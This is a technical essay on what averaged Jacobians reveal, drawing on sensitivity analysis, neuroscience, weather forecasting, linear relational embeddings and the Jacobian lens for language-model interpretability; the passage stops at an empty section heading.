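For example, suppose ten streams feed a tank, and each can differ from its usual flow by up to 0.5 in either direction. The tank overflows if the total excess is above 1. Changing one stream at a time never produces an excess above 0.5, so a modeller who records only whether the tank overflows will conclude that none of the streams matters. But if the flows vary independently and evenly over their ranges, the tank overflows about 14% of the time. A modeller who recorded the total flow would have measured each stream's effect correctly, because the total is the sum of the flows.

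The geometry does show that few points in the cube lie near its centre. With ten inputs, a random point is typically about 0.9 from the centre, while a run that varies one input at a time stays within 0.5 of it. With 4,000 inputs, roughly the number of coordinates in a residual stream, the typical distance is 18.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, measured how common it is to vary one model input at a time. They searched for articles from 2012 to 2017 on the sensitivity analysis of models, took the twenty most cited in each of 19 subject areas, and kept 280. One-at-a-time methods appeared in 34% of them and global methods, which explore the whole range of the inputs, in 41%. The remaining 25% had no sensitivity analysis or didn't make the method clear. About 7% of the models were clearly linear, and 61% were clearly nonlinear.

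Saltelli and colleagues count between just over 20% and 65% of these papers as inadequate, depending on the assumptions. The lower figure assumes that every model of unclear type is linear. Fields also differed widely in their use of global methods, which appeared in more than 70% of papers in immunology and microbiology but only about 10% in pharmacology and toxicology.

More recent figures from one area of economics are worse. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, reviewed 131 papers on the value of being able to delay, expand or abandon an investment. Of these, 66% used one-at-a-time analysis and only four papers used global methods. Yet these models routinely multiply price by quantity, so the two inputs interact. If both rise by 50%, revenue rises by 125%, but adding their separate effects gives 100%.

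Critics of one-at-a-time analysis responded with better, global methods, including Sobol indices and the Morris method. They also wrote software and handbooks, and have held a conference every three years since 1995. The methods work, but most modellers haven't adopted them. In *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis*, Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024) examined 16,513 publications and found that global methods still account for roughly a fifth of them.

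Computing time is only part of the explanation. Slides by Pianosi on environmental modelling show that global analyses have not become more complex as computing power has grown. Saltelli and colleagues suspect that researchers copy the methods of highly cited papers, many of which are flawed. They add that varying all inputs at once makes models crash more often, and that an honest analysis may give a range of outcomes wider than its commissioners want.

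This criticism applies only partly to the mean Jacobian. Saltelli and colleagues classify a method as global if it takes derivatives at many points across the input space, and the mean Jacobian averages derivatives taken at activations that really occur. But like any matrix, it predicts the effect of a joint change by adding the separate effects. Before relying on it for joint changes, a researcher should push the residual stream along two directions together, for at least some pairs, and compare the result with the sum of the effects of the two separate pushes.

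### The average stimulus before a spike

Neuroscientists who study vision often show an animal random flickering patterns while recording the spikes (brief electrical pulses) of one neuron. They then average the patterns that came just before the spikes. This spike-triggered average is closely related to the mean Jacobian.

Let $x$ be the stimulus, written as a vector of independent standard normal values, and let $r(x)$ be the neuron's firing rate. Each stimulus counts in proportion to the spikes it triggers, so

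$$\text{STA} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x\,r(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[r(x)]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\nabla r(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[r(x)]}$$

The second step is to apply Stein's lemma, by which the spike-triggered average equals the average derivative of the firing rate divided by the average rate. Experimenters can't differentiate a living neuron's response directly, but they can use random stimuli to estimate its average derivative up to this scaling.

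Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, describe a common model of such neurons, in which a few linear filters process the stimulus and the cell combines their outputs nonlinearly. With a single filter $k$, the firing rate is $g(k \cdot x)$ for some curve $g$, and the derivative of the rate with respect to the stimulus is $g'(k \cdot x)\,k$. This derivative points along $k$ for every stimulus, so its average does too, unless the average slope of $g$ is zero. Averaging the derivative can thus recover the filter exactly, up to a scale factor, even when the cell is strongly nonlinear.

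Simple cells in the primary visual cortex fit this model fairly well, but complex cells do not. An idealized complex cell responds just as strongly to a white bar on a black background as to a black bar on a white one. The two patterns cancel, so the spike-triggered average is a uniform grey, as if the cell responded to nothing.

The simplest example is a cell whose firing rate is $y = x^2$. Let $x$ now be a single number, the strength of the cell's preferred pattern in the stimulus, which is negative when the pattern is reversed. Let $z$ be the strength of another pattern, which the cell ignores. The average slope of the firing rate is $\mathbb{E}[2x] = 0$. The average of $x$ before a spike is $\mathbb{E}[x \cdot x^2] = 0$ as well, and so is the average of $z$. We therefore cannot tell from these averages which pattern the cell detects and which it ignores.

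But the stimuli that trigger spikes are unusual in another way. When $x$ is near 0 the cell hardly fires, and when $x$ is near 2 or −2 it fires a lot. The triggering stimuli are therefore more spread out along $x$ than stimuli in general. Spike-triggered covariance measures this spread:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x^2 \cdot x^2]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]} = 3, \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[z^2 \cdot x^2]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]} = 1$$

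Across all stimuli, the variance is 1 in every direction. Among triggering stimuli, it is 3 along $x$ and still 1 along $z$, so the average missed the $x$ direction. In a real experiment, we don't know which direction to check, so we compute the covariance matrix of the triggering stimuli and find its eigenvectors, which include the directions of greatest and least variance. A variance well above 1 indicates a pattern that excites the cell in both its normal and reversed forms, and a variance well below 1 indicates one that suppresses firing.

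The method found filters in complex cells of cats and in retinal cells of macaques. It also showed that the average was incomplete even for cells where it had seemed to work. Rust and colleagues (2004) found at least two excitatory directions in simple cells and as many as seven in complex cells, and every cell had at least as many suppressive directions as excitatory ones. So even when the spike-triggered average is clearly nonzero, it may show only one of several things a cell responds to.

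Covariance analysis also has weaknesses. It needs much more data than averaging does, and it always finds directions at right angles to each other, though a cell's actual filters may not be. *Dimensionality reduction in neural models*, by Pillow and Simoncelli, presents a method that uses changes in the average and the variance together.

Covariance can also miss a direction entirely. When the spike-triggered average is zero, the variance along $x$ exceeds 1 by $\mathbb{E}[r'']/\mathbb{E}[r]$, the average curvature divided by the average rate. The average curvature, like the average slope, can be zero even when the rate depends on $x$. For example, if the rate is $(x^2 - 3)^2$, the cell fires at a rate of 9 when $x = 0$, stops firing near $x = \pm 1.7$, and fires at a rate of 36 when $x = \pm 3$. The triggering stimuli still have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so neither the spike-triggered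 average nor the covariance detects the response to $x$.

Many transformers divide the residual stream vector by a measure of its size before each layer processes it. Like $x^2$, this divisor stays the same when the sign of its input is reversed. If activations were spread symmetrically around zero, the divisor's average derivative would be zero, even though the divisor affects everything the layer receives.

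A researcher should also check the mean squared slope before concluding from a zero in the mean Jacobian that a direction has no effect on a network's output. The mean squared slope is 4 for $x^2$ and 96 for the rate that covariance does not detect.

### How long a linear forecast lasts

Weather forecasters don't need to average their Jacobians. They can compute a new one for each day's weather, and it can still mislead them.

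A weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which in 2001 consisted of about ten million numbers. The estimate always contains errors, and forecasters want to know how these will grow. A tangent linear model approximates this growth by multiplying a small initial error by the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives, of each forecast step in turn.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts used a linearized model to find the errors that would grow fastest over 48 hours. It then ran a set of forecasts, called an ensemble, from starting points shifted by combinations of those errors. This method makes sense only if errors of realistic size still grow as the linearized model predicts for 48 hours. Forecasters commonly believed they did for two or three days.

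Gilmour, Smith and Buizza (2001), in *Linear Regime Duration*, tested this belief with the full nonlinear model. They took pairs of forecasts whose starting points had been shifted by the same amount in opposite directions. Let $\delta_+$ and $\delta_-$ be the differences between these two forecasts and the unshifted one at some later time. If errors grow linearly, the two differences remain mirror images and add up to zero. The relative nonlinearity $Q$ measures how far they depart from this:

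$$Q = \frac{\|\delta_+ + \delta_-\|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|\delta_+\| + \|\delta_-\|\big)}$$

We can try this on $y = x^2$, starting from $x = 1$. Shifts of ±0.1 change the output by +0.21 and −0.19, so $Q$ is 0.02/0.20, or 0.1. Shifts of ±0.5 change it by +1.25 and −0.75, and $Q$ rises to 0.5. For a curve like this one, $Q$ is proportional to the size of the shift.

The European ensembles gave more than 2,000 pairs from 87 days. After 48 hours, $Q$ averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.42 to 1.08. $Q$ was already about 0.5 after 24 hours in ensembles from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction, which used a different method to choose the shifts. Gilmour and colleagues concluded that linear growth often lasts less than a day, and it never lasted two days in the cases they studied.

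They describe 0.70 as a 70% error in assuming linear growth, but more precisely it is the error from predicting one forecast as the mirror image of its partner. In the $x^2$ example, the derivative predicts changes of ±1 for the larger shifts, so it is off by 0.25 each time, half the error one would infer from $Q$. If the same holds for the weather, an exact tangent linear forecast would have been off by about 35% after 48 hours, a smaller but still substantial error.

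The test can also miss nonlinearity. For $y = x^3$ at $x = 0$, opposite shifts produce exactly opposite changes, so $Q$ is zero. But the derivative there is also zero, so the linear approximation predicts no change. Gilmour and colleagues warn about such cubic cases and treat $Q$ only as an upper limit on how long linear growth lasts.

How well a linear approximation holds depends heavily on the size of the initial error. In a model of a rotating tank of fluid, a laboratory stand-in for the atmosphere, small shifts from more than 80% of starting points were still growing almost linearly after five time steps. With shifts ten times as large, this was true for fewer than 10% of starting points.

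Moisture also shortens the linear period. Water vapour releases heat when it condenses, which happens only once the air is saturated, so a slight change in humidity can turn the heating on or off. Gilmour and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which linear and nonlinear forecasts remained highly correlated for 72 hours. That study left out moist processes, and its fixed boundary conditions also limited error growth. In a later model of a moist convective cloud, the outcome depended strongly on the size of the initial error.

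A tangent linear model can be wrong even for tiny errors if it omits part of the physics. The European model left out convection and radiation, and a 1999 comparison attributed most of the mismatch between its linear and nonlinear forecasts to such omissions, not to nonlinearity. The mirror-image test can't detect this problem because it never runs the tangent linear model. The test would have the same limitation for *R-Lens*, which holds parts of the network fixed during differentiation. Opposite pushes could show that the network responds linearly, but not that *R-Lens*'s modified matrix describes the response.

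The two obvious remedies were smaller shifts and a shorter period. The shifts had to match the real uncertainty about the current weather, so Gilmour and colleagues shortened the period from 48 hours to 24. They had hoped for a $Q$ below 0.4 at 24 hours but got about 0.55. This was better than 0.70, but they did not consider it low enough to justify the linear assumption. Over the seven days they tested, the new ensembles forecast the weather about as well as the old ones and needed less computation.

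So the old ensembles were no worse at forecasting, even though the argument for how to build them was wrong. Linear methods also helped forecasters decide where to take extra observations, which reduced forecast errors in the target regions by up to about 15% on average. A linear method can evidently be useful beyond the range where its derivation holds, but experiments then have to show that it is. The Jacobian lens's success in ablation tests may be a similar case, since ablation often makes large changes.

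In a network, the number of layers between the change and the output corresponds to forecast time. A researcher can push the residual stream by $+\delta$ and $-\delta$, run the remaining layers for each, and calculate $Q$ at every layer. The push should be as large as the change the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, such as the full strength of a concept in a real prompt. Checking individual prompts as well as the average is also useful. In the one weather forecast that Gilmour and colleagues mapped, strong nonlinearity was concentrated in a few places, some near areas of low pressure.

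## Can one averaged Jacobian reproduce how a language model recalls a fact?

One averaged Jacobian can reproduce how a model recalls some kinds of fact. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", a Jacobian averaged over eight other musicians often gives the same answer as the model's later layers. The same method nearly always fails when the question is who runs a company, even if the model knows the answer, and researchers disagree about why.

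### One map per relation

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) splits a fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as Miles Davis, "plays the instrument" and trumpet. The prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object. Let $s$ be the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name after some middle layer, and let $o$ be the final residual stream at the end of the prompt, which determines the next token. If the wording of the relation stays the same, $o = F(s)$ for some nonlinear function $F$.

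Near an example subject $s_i$ with Jacobian $J_i$, the Taylor expansion gives $F(s) \approx J_i s + [F(s_i) - J_i s_i]$. Averaging both parts over $n$ examples gives a matrix and a constant vector, the bias:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big]$$

The approximation for a new subject is then

$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

where $\beta$ is a rescaling factor. LRE stands for linear relational embedding, a name that Paccanaro and Hinton had used in 2001 for a similar scheme.

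Hernandez and colleagues used eight examples per relation. When computing the Jacobian for one, they listed the other seven in the prompt as completed facts to show what kind of answer was expected. Their dataset had more than 10,000 facts across 47 relations, covering word forms, common sense and stereotypes as well as knowledge about the world. They kept only the facts that the model being tested completed correctly. Most of their results are for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, but they also tested GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B.

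They defined faithfulness as the share of new subjects for which the LRE and the full model have the same top token. This test is coarse because it ignores any error in $o$ that leaves the top token unchanged. It also checks only the first token of the object, so "University" can count as a match even if the LRE doesn't identify which university.

### Results, and a second test by editing

In GPT-J, the LRE's faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations. For company CEOs, neither the LRE nor any other linear method tested got above 6%, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies.

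A map can predict the model's answers without describing how the model reaches them, so Hernandez and colleagues also used $W$ to change the answers. Suppose we want the model to say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. We take the final state $o'$ that the model produces for a guitarist and work backwards to an edit of the subject's state:

$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

Here $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse that uses only the strongest directions of $W$, because inverting the weak ones amplifies noise. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the top token after the later layers run on $s + \Delta s$.

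| Relation (GPT-J) | Distinct answers in the dataset | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative form of an adjective | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Capital of a country | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Instrument a person plays | 6 | 59% | 76% |
| Headquarters of a company | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Mother of a person | 962 | 14% | 39% |
| CEO of a company | 287 | 6% | 31% |

Edits succeeded more often than predictions for nearly every relation, partly because editing is easier. The target state $o'$ comes from running the whole model on the other subject, so the matrix doesn't have to produce the new answer by itself. The edits were also larger than the LRE implies, because Hernandez and colleagues left out the further division by $\beta$ that comes from solving the LRE for $\Delta s$. They did so because bigger edits worked better. The test therefore supports the directions in $W$ more than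 the size of the effects the LRE predicts.

The LRE can also reveal an answer that the model doesn't give. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked for the capital. GPT-J gave the true answer in 2% of 11,891 such prompts, while applying the LRE to the subject's state gave it in 54%. For relations like this one, the subject's state evidently contains the answer whether or not the model uses it.

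### Which parts of the formula are necessary

Four simpler methods were less faithful than the LRE. One applies the unembedding directly to $s$, as the logit lens does, which leaves out both $W$ and $b$. Another adds the average difference between $o$ and $s$ to each subject's state, which keeps a constant but leaves out $W$. A third computes the LRE from the subject's embedding, before any layer has processed it. Its low scores suggest that the early layers add much of the information the LRE uses.

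The fourth was a linear regression on the same eight examples. Its poor result doesn't show that the mean Jacobian would beat a regression fitted to more examples. Each Jacobian contains the slope along all 4,096 coordinates of GPT-J's residual stream, but eight subjects differ from each other in at most seven independent directions, so a regression on them can't estimate the slope in the remaining directions.

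Raising the rescaling factor $\beta$ from 1 to the chosen value of 2.25 also increased average faithfulness in GPT-J from 43% to 59%. With $\beta = 0$, the LRE gives the same output for every subject but still scores 17%, because some relations have only a few possible answers.

The need for $\beta$ contradicts the assumption that justified the averaging. Hernandez and colleagues had modelled $F$ as an affine function plus an error whose average derivative is zero, which would give $W$ the right slope without $\beta$. When they compared pairs of subjects, the true change in $o$ was about 2.5 times the predicted change for athletes' sports and 4.2 times for capital cities. They attribute this to layer normalization, which discards a vector's overall size, so $W$ may get the direction of a change right but not its magnitude.

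Small derivatives at the subjects would have the same effect. In the earlier logistic example, the straight line joining the points at −3 and +3 is 3.3 times as steep as the curve at either point. The mean Jacobian uses only the slopes at real subjects, but the change in output from one subject to another depends on the slopes between them. A single scaling factor can correct for this only if the shortfall is similar in every direction that matters.

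### What the matrix does and what the bias does

*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) compared the matrix without the bias, $Ws$, with the full LRE in GPT-J. It used an adapted set of word analogies with 40 categories of 50 pairs each. On 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, the matrix alone was 90% faithful and the full LRE 95%. On the remaining relations, which covered word meanings and encyclopedic facts, the figures were 40% and 61%.

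For word-form relations such as "walk" to "walked", Xia and Kalita found that the matrix often favoured the correct full form over the bare stem, and that adding a constant to the subject's state could not reproduce the relations. These results suggest that the matrix does more than copy the subject, even though copying could get the first token right when both words begin alike.

Xia and Kalita found a similar contrast in Llama-7b across several languages. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone scored 56% and the full LRE scored 68%. For object colours, the matrix alone scored 19% and the full LRE 70%, while adding only the bias to the subject's state scored 45%. A constant that favours colour words helps with every object, but no single constant can turn each noun into its own plural. Xia and Kalita picked the best layer for each relation and used $\beta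 = 7$, about three times the earlier value for the same model. They did not test editing.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, separated the two parts more directly. They rewrote the LRE as the average output for the example subjects plus a correction for how the new subject differs from them:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i F(s_i) + \beta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i(s - s_i)$$

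If $\beta$ is too small, the first term dominates and nearly every subject gets the same answer, which is another reason to rescale.

Rohweder and colleagues then swapped parts of the LREs for two relations in OLMo-3-7B, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The model itself answered both questions correctly for all 22. The LRE for capitals got 12 right, and it still got 12 right when they kept its bias but used the matrix for largest cities. The reverse swap, which combined the bias for largest cities with the matrix for capitals, got 8 largest cities right instead of 12. The bias alone got none right for either relation. So for these two relations the matrices were nearly interchangeable, and the bias determined whether the output was a capital or a largest city.

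*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) reaches the related conclusion that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, rather than specific relations. Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a character trait worked on each other's subjects, with accuracies around 65%. The occupation map did better on character traits than the character-trait map did.

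They trained their maps on correct answers instead of averaging Jacobians, and produced all of them from one compact formula with shared parameters. Storing 47 separate matrices for GPT-J takes about 788 million numbers, but versions of the formula with fewer than a million parameters gave more correct answers than Jacobian-based LREs, which averaged 41%. The comparison isn't fair, because the training used far more than eight facts per relation. On new subjects from an enlarged set of 79 relations, the trained maps averaged 42%, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common answer. The formula could also produce maps for relations it had not seen, but only if they closely resembled ones it had. The exception was arithmetic, where it reached 96% on unseen operations such as adding a particular number.

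### Predicting success from a neutral prompt

If the matrix mostly reads out what the subject's state already contains, we should be able to tell which relations will work without mentioning them. Rohweder and colleagues tested this with a variant of the Jacobian lens called the entity lens. They averaged Jacobians over entities of one type, such as countries or people, in the prompt "{} is known for". They then applied the averaged Jacobian to each subject's state and recorded how highly it ranked the model's answer to a question about a specific relation. They built the lens without using the relation or any of its objects.

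Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the median rank of the answer predicted the LRE's faithfulness with a rank correlation of 0.74. Adjusting for how many subjects share an answer and how common the answer tokens are raised the correlation to 0.78. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when all relations about any one type of entity were left out.

The result is less clear in other models. The correlation was 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B but only 0.43 in GPT-J. In Qwen3-8B, applying the unembedding directly to the subject's state predicted faithfulness better than the entity lens did, with a correlation of 0.79 against 0.66, so the Jacobian may not be essential. The entity lens reached 0.66 only after the researchers added a line break to the start of the prompt. The original prompt gave 0.34. The OLMo figure also required a correction. For two relations whose answers are years, the LRE and the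 model at first agreed perfectly because both were predicting a space. Without the correction, the correlation would have been 0.42.

The choice of examples can also change a readout. The main version of the entity lens subtracts the states of the reference entities from the subject's. For French speakers, the median rank of the word "French" was 47 with eight speakers of other languages as references, but 665 with eight French speakers, because the subtraction removed what the subject and references had in common. Without the subtraction, the choice of references made little difference.

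### Why company CEOs fail

Hernandez and colleagues attribute the failures to nonlinear computation in the later layers. They note that the approximation does worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies, and suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at one layer.

This could happen with a simple lookup. Suppose a later layer has a unit that computes $\max(0,\, k \cdot s - \theta)$ and is active only when $s$ represents one particular company, when it adds the CEO's name. The unit is off for eight other companies, so its derivative is zero for each of them. It therefore contributes nothing to the Jacobian averaged over those eight, although the model answers correctly.

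A transformer can also store facts in a way that suits averaging. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, construct a small transformer in which each subject's vector contains the answers for all $R$ relations in separate blocks. The relation in the prompt acts as a gate, so a later layer passes on only the block for that relation. With the relation fixed, the output is exactly linear in the subject's vector, and an LRE would reproduce it exactly. Averaging over all the relations would instead pass on every block at strength $1/R$, so the average is useful only when the relation is fixed.

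Rohweder and colleagues favour the explanation that an LRE works when the subject's state readily evokes the answer. This is common for a country's capital but rare for a person's father, since few people are known for their father. Their explanation is compatible with the lookup account, because if the answer is missing from the subject's state, a model that answers correctly has to find it in a later layer. The disagreement is over whether the strength of the answer in the subject's state is enough to explain which relations fail.

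The correlation with the entity lens can't settle this, because the lens is itself an averaged Jacobian and a nonlinear lookup would lower its score as well as the LRE's. Better evidence comes from a measure that doesn't use Jacobians. Rohweder and colleagues let the model write freely about each subject and counted how often it mentioned the answer. The rank correlation between this count and faithfulness, calculated from their published figures for 14 relations, is about 0.70. The model mentioned the right country for 96% of cities, but the right father for only 11% of people.

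But the strength of the answer doesn't explain the most extreme failures. In OLMo-3-7B, the median rank the entity lens gave the model's own answer was around 31,000th for both company CEOs and national currencies, yet the LRE was 5% faithful for CEOs and 40% for currencies. The lens also gave similar scores for people's fathers and the positions athletes play, where faithfulness was 7% and 61%. Rohweder and colleagues point to the number of possible answers. With hundreds of possible names, a small error in $o$ is enough to rank the wrong one first, so even a nearly linear relation could score close to zero.

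The lens also doesn't predict individual facts well. Within a relation, the median correlation between the lens's and the LRE's rankings of the answer was only 0.24. Rohweder and colleagues attribute much of this to the dataset. For example, the model confused the actor Barry Sobel with a rabbi of the same surname, and it gave "University" as the first token of the university's name for 54 of 91 people.

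How often the training text mentions a fact also matters. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often subjects and objects appeared together in the training data of OLMo models. This count correlated with the success of LRE edits at 0.82. In OLMo-7B, edits nearly always succeeded more than 90% of the time for relations whose pairs appeared together more than about 1,000 times on average. For naming a star's constellation, where the average was about 21, the model was right 84% of the time but edits worked only 44% of the time. Frequency could underlie both other explanations, if repeated exposure leads a model to store an answer with its subject. In Rohweder and colleagues' data, though, the same kind of count had a correlation of 0.46 with faithfulness, and the entity lens predicted faithfulness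 better.

An LRE may also fail because of how it is estimated. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele et al., 2026) compared LREs with linear probes trained on thousands of sentences to reproduce a model's answers about properties such as tense and language. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe for language matched the model almost perfectly, while the LRE worked acceptably only for judging whether a sentence was true. The two methods used different prompts, so the gap may not come entirely from the averaging. Still, a failed LRE is only weak evidence that a relation is nonlinear.

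### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The first step is to train a linear map on the subject's state for several hundred companies and test it on companies whose CEOs never appeared in training. If the map succeeds, the answer was linearly available in that state and the average of eight Jacobians missed it. Ravfogel and colleagues ran a similar test. They trained linear probes on five models to predict six facts about companies, including the main founder. The probes ranked the correct answer first in 47% to 59% of cases on average, depending on the model. But they did not test CEOs, and because the average includes easier facts such as the country of incorporation, it doesn't show how well the probes found names.

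If the trained map fails, the answer may still be in the subject's state in some nonlinear form, or it may arrive later. Hernandez and colleagues replaced one subject's state with another's to find the upper limit for their edits. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher could do the same with two companies while holding the outputs of the later MLPs at the values they had for the original company. If the model then names the second company's CEO, the transplanted state must have contained the name. If it does so only when those MLPs run normally, they are probably looking it up. A lookup should also make the individual Jacobians vary from company to company, giving a low consistency ratio.

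One could test whether an LRE works because the answer is readily evoked by training two copies of a small model on the same facts, and training one of them on additional passages that often mention companies' CEOs in passing. If both copies answered questions about CEOs equally well but the LRE worked only in the copy trained on the extra passages, that would support Rohweder and colleagues' explanation much more strongly than a correlation across 28 relations can.

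## Does a Jacobian averaged over a whole corpus show what a language model is computing?

A Jacobian averaged over a whole corpus can reveal some of the intermediate concepts in a language model's computation, and replacing one of those concepts often changes the model's answer. It doesn't show how the model arrives at those concepts, and it misses some quantities that the model evidently uses. Most of the evidence comes from the Jacobian lens, which uses one matrix per layer for every kind of text. This is a much broader use of averaging than the maps for single relations, where Hernandez and colleagues kept the question fixed and averaged over eight subjects.

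### Building the matrix

For each layer $\ell$, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the lens matrix as

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\;t,\;t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the residual stream at the last layer and position $t'$. The average covers all pairs of positions with $t' \ge t$ in 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each that resemble pretraining text.

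A 128-token prompt has 8,256 such pairs of positions, and only 128 of them pair a position with itself. Those 128 probably contribute disproportionately, because the residual stream carries a change directly to the last layer at the same position, while only attention can carry it to another position.

The procedure uses backpropagation to compute the derivatives. It sums one coordinate of the final residual stream over all positions and differentiates the sum, so a single backward pass gives one row of every earlier layer's matrix. Summing over later positions instead of averaging multiplies the matrix by a constant, which the readout's normalization removes. For a model with 4,096 coordinates, 1,000 prompts take about four million backward passes, though many can run in parallel. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) fitted a lens for Qwen3.6-27B in about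 three hours on at most three high-end GPUs.

### Reading an activation

To read an activation, we multiply it by the matrix and then apply the model's own last steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ is the unembedding, norm is the model's final normalization, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

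*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes a token's score before the softmax as the inner product of the activation with a fixed vector, divided by a positive number that is the same for every token. The ranking of tokens therefore depends only on the inner products. The fixed vector is the token's lens vector, and each token has one at each layer.

A derivative describes small changes, but the lens multiplies its averaged Jacobian by the entire activation. The lens also has no intercept, whereas Hernandez and colleagues added a constant vector to theirs. So $J_\ell h$ is the scaled-up average effect of adding a tiny multiple of $h$ to the residual stream in ordinary text, not an estimate of the final residual stream. Using it to describe what the full activation does in its own prompt is an extrapolation that researchers have to test by experiment.

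Dropping the intercept changes which words rank highest. Suppose the final score of "the" is 4 in every context, and the final score of "spider" is half the strength of a spider feature. In a prompt where that strength is 2, the model scores "the" at 4 and "spider" at 1, so it predicts "the". The lens drops the constant 4, so it scores them at 0 and 1 and ranks "spider" first. The lens would be a poor predictor of the next word here, but its output would be more informative about the activation.

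### Recovering known intermediate steps

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on prompts where they knew an intermediate concept that the model had to work out. The six sets of prompts covered multi-step facts, word associations, translation, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and typos. The concept was always a single token that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They chose one position per prompt in advance and counted the concept as recovered at $k$ if it was among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer. Each lens's score combined its recovery rates over a range of $k$, so a lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1.

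The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step facts and associations and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the readout position came just before a full stop or a line break, so a lens trained to match the next token would probably show little else.

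The three lenses gave different results on one of the multi-step prompts. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below about 58% of the model's depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onwards, and "Mars" appeared only lower in its list.

The lens can also show steps in sequence. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49. In the readouts, 21 reached the top of the ranking first, 42 followed about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 came last.

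### Removing and swapping concepts

A word can appear in a readout without the model using the corresponding direction. Gurnee and colleagues therefore removed the intermediate concept's lens vector from the residual stream and measured how much the output probabilities changed. On the multi-step prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's vector changed the probabilities roughly twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' vectors.

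The researchers also swapped concepts. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", they measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" lens vectors the activation contained, exchanged the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step factual prompts, swapping in a random concept from the same category produced the answer that fit the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the directions of the other two lenses succeeded less often in all three models.

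Swapping the intermediate concepts started to work a median of about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves, which suggests that later layers were computing the answer from the animal. If the "ant" vector contained a bit of "6", so that the swap inserted the answer directly, both swaps should have started to work at the same depth.

A third experiment measured how much of a concept's representation the lens captures. There are more tokens than coordinates, so combinations of all the lens vectors can produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore counted only combinations of a few vectors with positive weights. They recorded the activation before the model's reply to "Tell me about {concept}", subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the result into the best combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The combination accounted for only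 6–7% of the variance.

They then asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it, and tried to replace its choice with another item.

| Direction of the swap | New item among the model's top five outputs |
|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | 88% |
| Part of the concept vector inside the lens's space | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

The researchers scaled all the perturbations to the same size, so the table compares directions at equal strength. The part of the original concept vector inside the lens's space is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector. The task also favours the lens, because its vectors are by definition the directions that make a model more likely to say a word.

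A version with two-step questions is more convincing because the model has to answer with something other than the swapped concept. Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. Swapping only the part of each vector inside the lens's space gave the new answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping only the remainder did so in 28%. This rate fell to 6% when they held the related lens directions at their original values, so most of the remainder's effect passed through those directions in later layers.

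### Quantities the lens does not show

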